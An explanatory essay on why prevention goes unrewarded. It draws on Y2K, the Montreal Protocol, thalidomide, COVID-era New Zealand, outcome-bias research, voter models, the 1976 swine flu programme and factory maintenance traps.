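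Anyone can call a precaution excessive after the danger has passed, so a careful sceptic's assessment is more useful if it was published beforehand. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999), published three weeks before the year 2000, describes a survey of systems at Cambridge University, whose more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges do everything from treating patients to running particle accelerators. In July 1998 Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the university, had put the chance of no measurable damage to the economy at 20%. The survey changed his mind. Departments had repaired or replaced some systems, but none of the bugs they found would have had a serious effect if left until January. If an electronic entry system failed, for example, someone could fit an ordinary metal lock in half an hour.

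Anderson had also noticed that British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending hundreds of millions of pounds while their counterparts in Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, did nothing. He thought they couldn't both be right.

### What the comparison can and cannot show

Both could have been right, because the countries that did little benefited from the work of those that did a lot. In 1996 repairing a line of mainframe code cost one or two dollars. By the end, automated tools had cut that to a few cents, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations. Late starters also learned what they could ignore. Koskinen's favourite example was lifts, which engineers tested for about a year before deciding they were safe. Even Cambridge benefited from others' work. Its most expensive affected equipment, such as magnetic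 resonance scanners, would have failed without software patches from the manufacturers.

A child who misses a vaccination in a town where everyone else is vaccinated will probably stay healthy, but this doesn't show that the town could have done without the vaccine. Similarly, Italy's experience can't show what would have happened if everyone had waited, because other countries did more than Italy. Koskinen believed that if everyone had waited until early 1999, the big banks would never have finished.

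Quiggin has two replies. The first is that if the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices, each needing its own check, advice from abroad couldn't have removed it. The second is that if Italy could simply rely on other countries' work, Australia didn't need to spend an estimated A$12 billion. This second point is a strong criticism of Australian policy, but not every country could have relied on others to do the work.

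The comparison also depends on how little the laggards really did. Thomas quotes Cooperation Center figures of $195 per telephone line in the United States and $97 in Italy, so Italy spent about half the American rate. These figures are uncertain because they count only $34 billion for the United States (apparently for 1999 alone), about a third of the Commerce Department's total. The Center argued that countries differed less than critics supposed once it adjusted for how many automated systems each had. But its adjusted index still ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, and cheaper tools are unlikely to explain all of that gap.

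No one knows how much failed, either. Companies had no reason to publicise faults they had quickly fixed, and the Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents despite reliable news reports of some. In surveys before 2000, more than 70% of American companies said they had already had Y2K failures, but the public heard about almost none of them. Koskinen's council took this partly as a sign that most faults were easy to fix, and Quiggin takes it as support for fixing systems only after they fail.

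Most plausibly, repairs to large, date-dependent systems prevented serious trouble, while much of the checking in small firms and of ordinary equipment achieved little. Both sides are closer to this view than their rhetoric suggests. Quiggin exempts critical systems from his advice, and Koskinen said that many smaller organisations had come through well with late, improvised repairs. They disagree about how much of the money was well spent. *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, a column in a computing magazine, contains a guess that 99% of the spending on repairs was worthwhile. Neither that figure nor Quiggin's claim that "most" was wasted comes from a cost-benefit calculation. The 17-page official Australian report on the programme didn't include one. Twenty-five years after the event, Quiggin, in *Y2K*, could still find almost no serious peer-reviewed research on whether the effort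 had been worth its cost.

The public made up its mind much sooner. Quiggin cites a survey from 2000 in which 63% of 1,750 computing professionals and consumers thought Y2K had been mostly hype. By October 2003, most of a sample of 160 news stories mentioning Y2K described it as either an unfounded scare or the cause of a boom and slump in equipment sales. Koskinen found it ironic that people doubted the problem because the repairs had gone so well. An article in Slate criticises the use of the quiet outcome as an argument for ignoring warnings about climate change. This looks like the preparedness paradox, but only for the repairs that were needed. The public was right to think that organisations wasted money when they paid somebody to certify their microwave ovens.

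Governments and companies spent enormous sums on preventing Y2K failures and got very little credit for it. So Y2K also doesn't fit well with the theory that they neglect prevention because it earns no credit. Quiggin argues that they spent so much because managers feared blame and lawsuits if a system failed, and knew that nobody would punish them for spending too much.

### The ozone layer and the "world avoided"

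*The Prophet's Paradox*, a Marginal Revolution blog post about pandemic preparation, mentions a critic who called the 1980s warnings about ozone and skin cancer exaggerated because the predicted disaster never came. The post replies that government action was part of the reason it never came. In this case, scientists can estimate what would have happened without that action.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so less ozone eventually means more cancer. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit these gases, and they later tightened the limits into a near-complete ban.

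A "world avoided" study calculates each link of this chain as if there had been no treaty. Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA published the best-known one in 2009. They assumed that emissions would have kept growing by 3% a year and ran a computer model of the atmosphere's chemistry and circulation forward to 2065. In the simulation, 17% of the ozone present in 1980 was gone by 2020, and 67% by 2065. Summer levels of skin-burning ultraviolet radiation at northern mid-latitudes had more than doubled by 2060.

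Other researchers have combined such results with data on how skin cancer rises with exposure to estimate how many cases the treaty prevents. Arjan van Dijk and colleagues estimated in 2013 that by 2030 it would be preventing about two million cases a year worldwide, or 14% of the total. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated in 2020 that it would prevent 443 million cases and 2.3 million deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

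The whole world shares one ozone layer, so researchers can't compare countries the treaty protected with countries it didn't. Other evidence makes the estimates credible. Chemists have measured the reactions in the laboratory. In 1987 a research aircraft flew into the Antarctic ozone hole and found that ozone fell where chlorine monoxide, a product of the reaction, rose. Models built on this chemistry reproduce the observed ozone losses, and a separate group using a different model also projected a worldwide collapse by the middle of this century without the treaty. The theory also implied that ozone would begin to recover once the gases declined, and it has begun to recover over Antarctica.

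The weakest assumption is that people would not have responded to the damage. In Newman's scenario, manufacturers increase their output for decades while the ozone layer disappears, and no government intervenes. Without the Montreal Protocol, governments would probably have reached a later, more panicked agreement, and people might also have stayed out of the sun. The figures for 2065 or for people born in 2100 are therefore best read as the harm from never acting at all. The estimates for the next few years depend less on guesses about how people would have responded.

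Scientists can model how much ozone would have been lost without action because the same few chemical reactions destroy ozone everywhere. Y2K has no equivalent model. Building one would require knowing how millions of different systems would have failed if nobody had repaired them in advance, and how quickly people would then have fixed them. Even for ozone, few citizens can check the calculation. They have to trust the scientists, and people who already think the warning was exaggerated may not.

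### When other countries show what would have happened

Frances Kelsey had just joined the US Food and Drug Administration in September 1960 when she received an application from the manufacturer William S. Merrell to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Under the law of the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more. In early 1961 she read a British report of nerve damage in people who took the drug, and she asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy. Merrell complained to her superiors that she was being unreasonable.

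For more than a year she was in much the same position as the government in the worked example. She was imposing an obvious cost on a company, and nobody could see a benefit. Then in November 1961 a German doctor linked thalidomide to a wave of babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The drug injured roughly 10,000 children worldwide, several thousand of them in West Germany, which had less than a third of America's population. The United States had 17 known cases, some of them caused by samples Merrell had given to doctors. In July 1962 the Washington Post ran Kelsey's story on its front page. President Kennedy gave her the government's highest civilian service award the next month, and Congress tightened the drug laws that autumn.

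This comparison is more convincing than most because German and American women would have taken the same pill, and the injuries were so unusual that doctors could hardly blame them on anything else. Kelsey had insisted on proper evidence without predicting these injuries, which were far worse than the danger she suspected. Her fame also depended on other countries' failure to do the same. If every regulator had held thalidomide back, nobody would have discovered what it did to unborn children, and she might be remembered, if at all, for keeping what seemed a useful sedative off the market.

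New Zealand's 2020 election offers a similar comparison. The country closed its borders in March and imposed a strict lockdown that ended the first wave of COVID-19. By the election on 17 October, the disease had killed 25 people in a population of five million. That is five deaths per million, compared with more than 600 per million in both Britain and the United States, and New Zealanders saw those countries on the news every night. In February, a poll had put Jacinda Ardern's Labour Party five points behind its main rival, the National Party. By May, the same pollster had Labour thirty points ahead. Labour went on to win 50% of the vote, up from 37% in 2017, and formed the first outright parliamentary majority since the country adopted proportional representation in 1996.

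Voters probably did reward prevention to some extent because they could see the alternative, but several other things also helped Labour. Leaders in many countries became more popular in the first months of the pandemic, including some whose countries suffered badly. National changed its leader twice that year. The government had also paid out billions of dollars in wage subsidies, and Healy and Malhotra found that direct payments are the kind of spending American voters reward. Britain and the United States are also imperfect comparisons for a remote island country that had several weeks' more warning, although those advantages can't easily explain a hundredfold difference in deaths. Whatever gratitude voters felt didn't last. In 2023, with Ardern gone and prices rising, Labour's share of the vote fell to 27%.

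### Judging decisions by how they turned out

People can judge a decision better if they know what would have happened otherwise, but knowing how it actually turned out can mislead them. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed that outcomes can mislead in five experiments with university students, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart disease, knowing that some patients die from the operation. Participants read either that the man survived or that he died, and then rated the quality of the decision. They understood that they had all the relevant information the doctor had, so the result told them nothing new about whether the choice had been sensible. They still rated the doctor's thinking as better when the patient lived, an effect Baron and Hershey called outcome bias. When asked, participants thought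 the outcome shouldn't count.

Outcome bias can occur even when people know the exact odds, whereas the hindsight bias in the drawbridge experiment involved misjudging how likely the event was. People can think less of someone for being unlucky, or too well of someone who was lucky, such as a government that skips a flood barrier, spends the money on a tax cut and has no flood.

Baron and Hershey also found that when people judged someone who had chosen between two gambles, they rated the person's thinking as better if the rejected gamble turned out badly. This is closer to Kelsey's case, because her admirers had seen how the rejected option turned out. Most people who prevent a disaster can't show what would have happened otherwise, even if their decision was just as good.

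People may give a careless manager credit when luck prevents a disaster, even if the near miss revealed the danger. For their 2008 article, *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants, including students and NASA staff, to assess the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped a review under time pressure. Some read that the mission succeeded, and others that a design flaw ruined it. A third group read that the flaw appeared but the spacecraft survived because of the way it happened to be facing the sun. Participants judged the lucky manager much more like the successful one than the one who failed, although the manager's choices were the same in all three versions.

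Near misses also affected people's decisions. In later experiments, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin asked people whether they would buy flood insurance or evacuate before a hurricane. Those who had read that a house had escaped damage in earlier storms by chance were less likely to say they would than those who had read nothing about earlier storms. This held for people with a special interest in natural disasters as well as for the general public.

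Some of that may be reasonable. If nobody knows how strong a house is, surviving a storm is slight evidence that it is strong. Suppose a storm would wreck a weak house 30% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. The strong house is then about 1.3 times as likely to survive one storm (90% versus 70%). But in the evacuation experiment, the researchers told participants the probability of damage, so participants had much less to learn from past luck, yet the effect remained strong.

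How people describe a near miss can affect whether they become more or less cautious. In a 2012 article covering hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and more precautions when the description made clear how close the disaster had come. This finding is part of the case for near-miss reporting systems in industries such as aviation.

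## Would rational, attentive voters reward prevention?

Voters might give little credit for prevention even if they follow politics closely and value the future. Political scientists call voters rational if they draw sensible conclusions from the evidence they have and choose whoever seems likely to govern better from now on. If an official built a flood wall last year, such voters would treat it only as evidence of what the official will do next, not as a reason for gratitude. They may have good reason to see it as a bad sign.

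### When spending looks suspicious

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, ask why democracies struggle to adopt policies that cost money immediately but bring benefits gradually. They use a mathematical model of elections in which politicians know their own motives but voters don't know them. Voters want the amount of prevention that is good for them, but they also want to avoid re-electing someone with the wrong motives. The model's solution is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

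In the equilibria that Gailmard and Patty describe, fully rational voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than is good for voters. They still re-elect incumbents at very high rates, and they would punish an incumbent who spent more.

A simplified example, which is not Gailmard and Patty's model, helps explain this. Suppose that 60% of politicians are public-minded and pay for a flood project only when the town needs one, which is 30% of the time. The other 40% are self-serving and always pay for one, because their friends get the contracts. Voters can see the spending but can't tell whether the town needed the project. Out of 100 incumbents, 18 public-minded and 40 self-serving politicians will spend. If voters see spending, they should therefore conclude that their incumbent has an 18 in 58, or 31%, chance of being public-minded. An untried challenger has a 60% chance,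 so voters choose the challenger even if they badly want flood protection.

Spending would still hurt an incumbent if voters trusted politicians more. If 90% of politicians were public-minded, voters would put the chance that an incumbent who spends is public-minded at 73%, compared with 90% for the challenger. In this example, spending counts against an incumbent whenever self-serving politicians spend more than public-minded ones. A trusted incumbent who spends would win re-election only with some other advantage, such as belonging to the party that most voters prefer.

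Self-serving politicians would soon notice that spending loses them elections, and those who valued the job more than the contracts would cut back. If they all stopped, only public-minded politicians would spend, so voters would begin to reward spending and self-serving politicians would have a reason to start again. Voters can't infer a politician's motives from spending when self-serving politicians spend as often as public-minded ones, 30% of the time.

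Public-minded politicians may adapt too, and that does more damage. A mayor who expects to do more good than a successor might skip a necessary project to stay in office. If every public-minded mayor reasoned this way, any mayor who did spend would look self-serving, so none would spend. Voters would know that their town was missing projects it needed. But the lack of spending would tell them nothing bad about any particular mayor, so they would have no reason to prefer a challenger. This version of the example comes close to Gailmard and Patty's result, in which there is too little prevention, incumbents are secure in office, and voters would punish any incumbent who spent on prevention.

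Gailmard and Patty say that their equilibrium implies some of the main findings about voting and disaster prevention. Healy and Malhotra's finding that prevention spending won no votes is compatible with this equilibrium, but equally compatible with voters never having noticed the spending. Real elections may also contain little direct evidence of voters punishing prevention spending, because incumbents who expect punishment will avoid the spending that would provoke it.

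### When voters cannot see the work

In Gailmard and Patty's model, voters respond to what an incumbent spends. But voters often can't observe prevention, for example when it consists of an official's time and attention. Fox and Van Weelden (2015), in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, study a policymaker who wants to keep his job and whose ability and actions are hidden from voters. Voters judge his ability by results. If a crisis could be catastrophic, they would be better off if he worked to prevent it. But when the crisis is rare enough, he instead works on things that benefit voters if no crisis comes.

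An example with invented numbers shows how strong this temptation can be. A mayor has time for one project before the election. Flood defences would cut the chance of a flood during the term from 4% to 2%. Road repairs would raise the chance of good roads by election day from 50% to 70%. A flood would cost the town $1 billion, and good roads are worth $10 million. On average, the defences would save the town $20 million and the repairs would be worth $2 million, so the town would want the defences.

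Voters can see the roads and would notice a flood, but they don't know how the mayor spent the time. Suppose they re-elect a mayor only if the roads are good and no flood has come. A mayor who chose defences then has a 49% chance of re-election, compared with 67% for one who chose roads. If defences always halve the risk of a flood, however high it is, a mayor who cares only about re-election would choose them only if the chance of a flood within the term were more than about 44%.

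Making the flood ten times as destructive would not change the mayor's choice. Voters can do no worse than end the mayor's career, and they would already do that after a $1 billion flood. The harm to the town keeps growing with the size of the flood, so the gap between what the town needs and what helps the mayor is widest for the most destructive disasters.

Nobody in this example is short-sighted, and voters have reason to look at the roads, because good roads are some evidence of a capable mayor. Fox and Van Weelden attribute the problem to the fact that the policymaker wants to keep his job and voters can't see what he did. If voters could see the mayor working on flood defences, they could re-elect him for it. In Gailmard and Patty's model, by contrast, voters punish higher spending. Publicising prevention could therefore win or lose votes, depending on whether voters mainly doubt that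 officials are doing the work or doubt their reasons for doing it.

### Visible and hidden counter-terrorism

Elections can also push officials toward prevention that voters can see. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, models voters, a government and a terrorist organisation. The government can use observable measures against one tactic, such as screening airline passengers. It can also use measures that voters can't observe but that work against many tactics, such as placing informers inside the group. When the government's priorities differ from the voters', electoral pressure leads it to put more into visible measures than is best for security.

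Terrorists make this worse by switching between methods of attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group can attack either aircraft or trains and succeeds half the time. Screening cuts its success against aircraft to 10%, so the group turns to trains and still succeeds half the time. For the same money, informers would cut its success against either target to 30%. Informers would therefore prevent two in five successful attacks and screening would prevent none, but voters can see only the screening. Real groups can't switch this easily, so real screening does more good than in this example.

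Taleb's cockpit doors are a visible measure against a single tactic, the kind a government would oversupply in Bueno de Mesquita's model. Yet Taleb expected the public to resent them. The two predictions may differ because Taleb's imagined voters in 2001 weren't expecting hijackers to fly airliners into buildings, while voters in a country already worried about terrorism want to see protection. If so, officials can earn credit for prevention when people fear the danger and can see the response, but they may earn it for the wrong measures.

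### Myopia, missing information and distrust

These models offer explanations other than myopia, the tendency to give too little weight to later benefits, for why prevention earns little credit. *The Curse of Intangibility*, a paper in progress by Todd Cherry and a co-author, distinguishes myopia from intangibility. It calls an outcome intangible when people can't observe it, distinguish it from noise, or attribute it to a cause. Someone could care as much about 2060 as about next year and still not know whom to credit for preventing a flood.

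The table sets out what each explanation predicts and what would help if it were the main one.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia: voters care too little about later benefits | Patient voters give more credit, and projects that pay off quickly win more votes | Projects with some immediate benefit, and borrowing that spreads the cost over the years of protection |
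| Missing information: voters don't know what officials did | Officials gain votes once voters learn about a project | Publicity and published inspection results |
| Distrust: voters suspect officials' motives | News of spending wins nothing or loses votes, unless voters can see that the official doesn't profit | Audits, independent selection of projects and rules against conflicts of interest |

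Voters can also lack information about the danger itself. In *The Problem of Prevention*, Benoît and Dubra (2007) argue that rational calculation often leads people to take too little care. One reason they give is that good experience with a poorly understood risk lowers people's estimate of it. Suppose a river floods in either 1% or 10% of years, and the people living beside it think both equally likely, so they estimate the yearly risk at 5.5%. After 20 dry years, they should lower that estimate to about 2.2%. But a river that really floods in 10% of years has a 12% chance of going 20 years without a flood. People living beside it would reach the same low estimate and could reasonably vote against a levee they need. A geologist's survey of old flood deposits might change their minds, but publicity about the mayor's record wouldn't.

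Successful ballot measures don't help much in choosing between the explanations. When Californians approved the levee bonds of 2006, the borrowing postponed the cost, which should appeal to myopic voters. The campaign told people about the project, and the measure limited how the money could be spent, so even someone who distrusted every politician in Sacramento could vote for it. The result is therefore consistent with all three explanations, although it rules out extreme versions of each, such as the claim that voters will never pay for a benefit that arrives later.

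Election results after disasters are also hard to interpret because even rational voters may react to events beyond a government's control. *Learning about Voter Rationality* argues that a disaster changes how much voters can learn about an incumbent, and that this alone is usually enough to change how rational voters behave. The paper therefore disagrees with Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who took such reactions as a sign that voters are poor at assigning credit and blame.

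For example, suppose voters think a mayor is 60% likely to be competent and the challenger 50% likely. If nothing happens, they keep the mayor. But suppose a storm comes, and competent mayors handle storms well 80% of the time and incompetent ones 40% of the time. After a bad response, voters think the mayor is only 33% likely to be competent, so they choose the challenger. Since a bad response is 36% likely, the storm cuts the mayor's chance of re-election from 100% to 64%, although no voter blames the mayor for the weather. A storm may also be the first time voters can see whether the town was ready, so a mayor who prepared well could gain from one. This gives even rational voters a reason to judge preparation mostly after disasters.

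### Whether fear of waste holds voters back

Some direct evidence supports the distrust account. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* reports that people are less willing to support spending on climate adaptation and mitigation if policymakers seem to benefit from the decisions. The simplified example depends on this kind of suspicion.

The surveys by Gilens and colleagues give the distrust account less support, since respondents rated waste as only a "fair" to "good" reason to prefer relief. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the arguments for prevention 0.64 on average and those for relief 0.47. People with little trust in government were less enthusiastic about prevention than others, as the distrust account predicts, but most of them still thought the government had spent too little on preparing for a pandemic before COVID-19.

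This is good evidence against the simple distrust account, that people oppose prevention because they expect officials to waste the money, but weaker evidence against Gailmard and Patty's account. An official can steal relief money too, so a suspicious voter has no particular reason to prefer relief and may want less of both. The average score for relief arguments also lies between "fair" and "good", so the waste argument wasn't necessarily weaker than a typical one. Most importantly, respondents were judging a policy, whereas Gailmard and Patty's voters are deciding whether to trust a particular politician.

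The imaginary governor in the same surveys provides a closer test. Respondents rewarded the governor for spending more on prevention, while voters in Gailmard and Patty's model would punish an incumbent for it. This result clearly favours lack of information over distrust of incumbents as the explanation. However, the researchers told respondents that the money went on prevention and gave them no reason to suspect the governor, whereas an opponent in a real campaign would give voters reasons for suspicion.

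Researchers could test distrust more directly by changing one detail about the governor. Some respondents would read that the firm building the flood wall had donated to the governor's campaign, and others that independent engineers had chosen the project. If distrust matters, the second group should still reward the governor, while the first should give a smaller reward or even a penalty. If people only lack information, both groups should reward the governor about equally, since both know about the wall.

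Independent checks might still help officials less than they hope. In the simplified example, suppose an auditor reports whether the town needed the project and is right 90% of the time. If the auditor approves the spending, voters should think the incumbent 54% likely to be public-minded. That is much higher than the 31% without an audit, but still slightly below the 60% for an untried challenger. A perfect auditor's approval would raise the figure to 60%. The incumbent would then escape punishment but earn no credit, because a self-serving politician would have built the necessary project too.

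Nicholas Short, who wrote the survey study with Gilens and Mendelberg, is more optimistic. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), he says officials should feel "emboldened" to invest more in prevention as responsibility for disasters moves back to states and local governments. This is sound advice if voters mainly lack information and officials publicise the work. If voters are suspicious, officials who follow it should let independent engineers publicly rank the projects before anyone awards a contract.

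## What do officials and organisations risk by acting early?

Officials who expect no credit for prevention might still act on a warning if acting were safe for them. They can act or wait, and the threat can turn out to be real or not. The table shows what people see afterwards in each of these four cases, assuming the action works completely.

| Official's choice | Was the threat real? | What people see afterwards | Likely credit or blame |
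|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Yes | A cost and no disaster | Little credit, some blame for the cost |
| Act | No | A cost and no disaster | Little credit, some blame for the cost |
| Wait | Yes | A disaster | Heavy blame |
| Wait | No | Nothing | None |

Successful action and needless action look the same, as with Taleb's cockpit doors, and critics can point to the cost of both. An official who waits gets into trouble only if the disaster happens.

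### When avoiding blame means waiting

Suppose an official faces a threat that has a 5% chance of being real. Acting would cost $100 million and, if the threat is real, prevent $10 billion of damage. On average, acting prevents $500 million of damage, so the public is better off if the official acts. The same is true at any probability above 1%.

An official who wants as little blame as possible makes a different calculation. Suppose the official would get 10 units of blame for spending money with nothing to show for it, and 100 for failing to prevent a disaster. If the chance of disaster is 5%, acting brings 10 units for certain, while waiting brings 5 on average. The official will therefore wait unless the chance of disaster is above 10%. When it is between 1% and 10%, the official waits even though acting is better for the public.

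That 10% threshold is the blame for acting divided by the blame for waiting, so a change in either can change the decision. If half of these disasters would happen after the official leaves office, the threshold doubles to 20%. If a written warning would later prove that the official knew of the threat, the blame for waiting might rise to 400 units, and the threshold would fall to 2.5%. If nobody minds the spending, the threshold can fall below 1%, and officials will act against threats too unlikely to justify the cost. Quiggin's account of Y2K, in which managers feared failure and nobody punished overspending, fits that last case.

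### Why blame may matter more than credit

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to voters' "negativity bias", their greater sensitivity to losses than to gains. To avoid blame, politicians try to keep painful choices off the agenda, pass them to somebody else, find a scapegoat, or join the popular side once it is clear which side that is. Prevention is an obvious choice to keep off the agenda because somebody has to pay for it now.

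There is some independent evidence of the bias. In 1975 the political scientists Howard Bloom and Douglas Price reported that the president's party lost votes in elections to the House of Representatives when incomes fell, but gained few when they rose. In later experiments, American voters were quicker to punish politicians for bad behaviour than to reward them for good, especially when the politician belonged to the other party. Politicians seem to judge their own staff in a similar way. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* describes a study by Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan in which performance data made elected officials more willing to hold public managers responsible only when the results were poor.

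Credit can still matter. Healy and Malhotra found that direct relief payments win votes, so politicians can earn credit as well as blame. A bias against losses favours waiting when the downsides of prevention are obvious and the disaster seems remote. But a disaster is a loss too, so a vivid warning can make the same bias favour acting early, as it did in the United States in 1976.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

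In January 1976, flu spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training centre in New Jersey. One sick man refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified his virus and three others as swine flu. Experts believed that this kind of virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. They also believed that few people under 50 would have any protection against it.

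Only about a dozen men were known to have fallen ill, but blood tests suggested that the virus had infected many more. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study requested by the next health secretary, put the number infected at up to 500. By March, however, nobody had found the virus spreading between people outside the fort.

When the CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March, most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't discuss those numbers. The agency's own staff had already worked out that they could be blamed whatever happened, which one of them later called a "no-win situation". If a pandemic came, people would be angry that they couldn't get vaccinated in time, or would catch something else and think the vaccine had failed. If it didn't come, critics would accuse the agency of crying wolf. So acting could bring blame even when the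 threat was real, because no vaccination programme works completely.

Waiting looked worse than acting early. A colleague warned the CDC's director, David Sencer, how it would sound if people died after the government had made a vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator". Sencer wrote a memo proposing to vaccinate all 213 million Americans within three months, at a cost of $134 million. He presented the decision as one to make within two weeks, because manufacturers needed to secure the eggs in which they grew the vaccine. He argued that the administration could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths.

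This changed the calculation for everyone above him. The health secretary, David Mathews, told Neustadt and Fineberg that no politician could face voters after a pandemic and explain that the odds had been only 2% or 5%. One of President Ford's aides called the memo "a gun to our head", because it would leak if they rejected it. Yet fear of blame doesn't fully explain Ford's decision. Several aides warned him that he had nothing to gain politically. Mathews offered to make the announcement for him, but Ford made it himself on 24 March, with the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin beside him. Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that he simply wanted to protect public health.

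Congress approved the money within about three weeks, but vaccination didn't begin until 1 October, partly because insurers wouldn't cover the manufacturers against lawsuits. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart conditions died soon after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. Investigators found no link to the vaccine. Among Americans in their early seventies, 10 to 12 in every 100,000 die each day, so some were bound to die shortly after a flu shot. The CDC publicised that figure only after the deaths. Neustadt and Fineberg think the agency should have prepared doctors and journalists beforehand.

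A real side effect emerged in November, when doctors in several states reported Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal, in people who had been vaccinated. The vaccine appeared to multiply the risk of the syndrome by eleven, to about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it was about 1 in 2 million. For the 40 million people vaccinated, those rates imply roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. Because there was almost no swine flu anywhere, even a small risk was hard to defend, and the government halted the programme on 16 December. By then the programme had vaccinated twice as many people as any previous flu campaign had in a single season.

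Sencer lost his job soon after Jimmy Carter's administration took office. The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, and his staff had decided that Sencer had run the CDC for too long and the swine flu programme had made him less effective. The news broke on 7 February 1977, while Sencer was at a public meeting about the vaccine. Many colleagues took it as punishment for doing his job, but new administrations often replace senior officials, so the case is less clear than they thought. Ford also lost office, but swine flu had hardly featured in the election campaign.

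### Which decision was wrong

Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticise Sencer's memo for combining two decisions with different deadlines, and they don't blame officials for failing to know that the pandemic wouldn't come. Manufacturers arguably had to start at once, but the government could have decided later whether to vaccinate everyone. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would make officials stockpile the vaccine instead, and nobody answered him. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend settling that question before a programme starts, so that officials can change course without seeming to admit a mistake.

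The CDC's staff had a serious objection to stockpiling. The vaccine took two weeks to work, and flu could spread across a city in less time.

As a rough calculation, suppose a pandemic would kill 50,000 Americans and vaccinating everybody would prevent half of those deaths. At a 2% chance of a pandemic, the lowest of the advisers' estimates, the programme would save 500 lives on average, for about $270,000 each. Vaccinating the whole country would also cause about 107 deaths at the rate seen in 1976, although nobody knew that in March. Even the lowest estimate could therefore justify the programme. But if the chance of a pandemic were below about 0.4%, vaccination would kill more people than it saved. After months without an outbreak anywhere, the chance could well have been that low by October, and a separate decision in the autumn would have forced officials to consider whether it was.

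Sencer defended the programme thirty years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). He and Millar accept that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves debate, but argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. They also point out, correctly, that if the virus had spread, the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed the risk of paralysis. In that case, the same programme would have looked farsighted.

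The World Health Organization met similar criticism after the 2009 swine flu pandemic proved much milder than feared. The Australian magazine Inside Story reports that two senior Canadian doctors blamed the "ballyhoo" on the organization for sticking rigidly to its existing plans.

Some warnings don't make waiting risky for any particular person. In 2015 the consultant Roger Dennis and his team warned New Zealand's businesses and government that a pandemic could disrupt the country's supply chains. Day and Dennis write that neither group made noticeable changes, and they now think the report was too dense and should have come with a video and a meeting of influential people. Those changes might have helped, but a public report full of recommendations still leaves nobody in particular to blame for ignoring it, whereas Sencer's memo required named officials to say yes or no by a certain date.

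### How firefighting crowds out prevention

Organisations can neglect prevention even when failures are frequent and the decision-makers don't face elections. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) examines why companies abandon methods that would make their factories and engineering teams work better. The title quotes an engineer at a car company. The article draws on more than a dozen case studies and describes the problem as a set of feedback loops, in which an action changes the conditions that led to it.

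When output falls short of its target, managers can get people to work harder or improve the process, for example by maintaining machines. Extra work raises output immediately. Maintenance lowers it at first, because mechanics have to stop machines that are still running, and raises it later. Under pressure, workers also take shortcuts, such as skipping maintenance. Output rises for a while because the machines don't deteriorate at once. When they do, output falls, the pressure returns, and there is even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

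An example with invented numbers shows how a temporary shortcut can become permanent. A team of mechanics has 400 hours a month. It spends 300 repairing 30 breakdowns and 100 on maintenance, just enough to keep breakdowns at 30. One month the manager takes 50 hours from maintenance to finish an urgent order. The next month there are 35 breakdowns, which take 350 hours to repair. Although the order is finished, the repairs leave only 50 hours for maintenance, so breakdowns rise again.

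Managers may also overestimate what pressure on workers achieves. Repenning and Sterman imagine workers who need six more productive hours a week. They get two by taking fewer breaks and four by cutting training and maintenance. The manager sees six extra hours, concludes that the workers had been lazy, and overestimates the effect of the pressure threefold. When output later falls, the manager applies more pressure. Meanwhile, the company promotes people who rescue troubled projects, and one project leader said he had risen this way. People promoted for such rescues tend to promote others like themselves.

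In 1991, the chemical company Du Pont found that it was spending 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants ran 10% to 15% less of the time. A team built a computer model of the problem and turned it into a game that let employees watch costs rise before falling. Maintenance costs dropped by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that didn't.

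BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, as managers who had played the game expected. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 stopping the plant from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known how to do this for eight years. Even so, after failing to find a buyer at a satisfactory price, BP announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery. Another company bought it in 1998 and kept it open.

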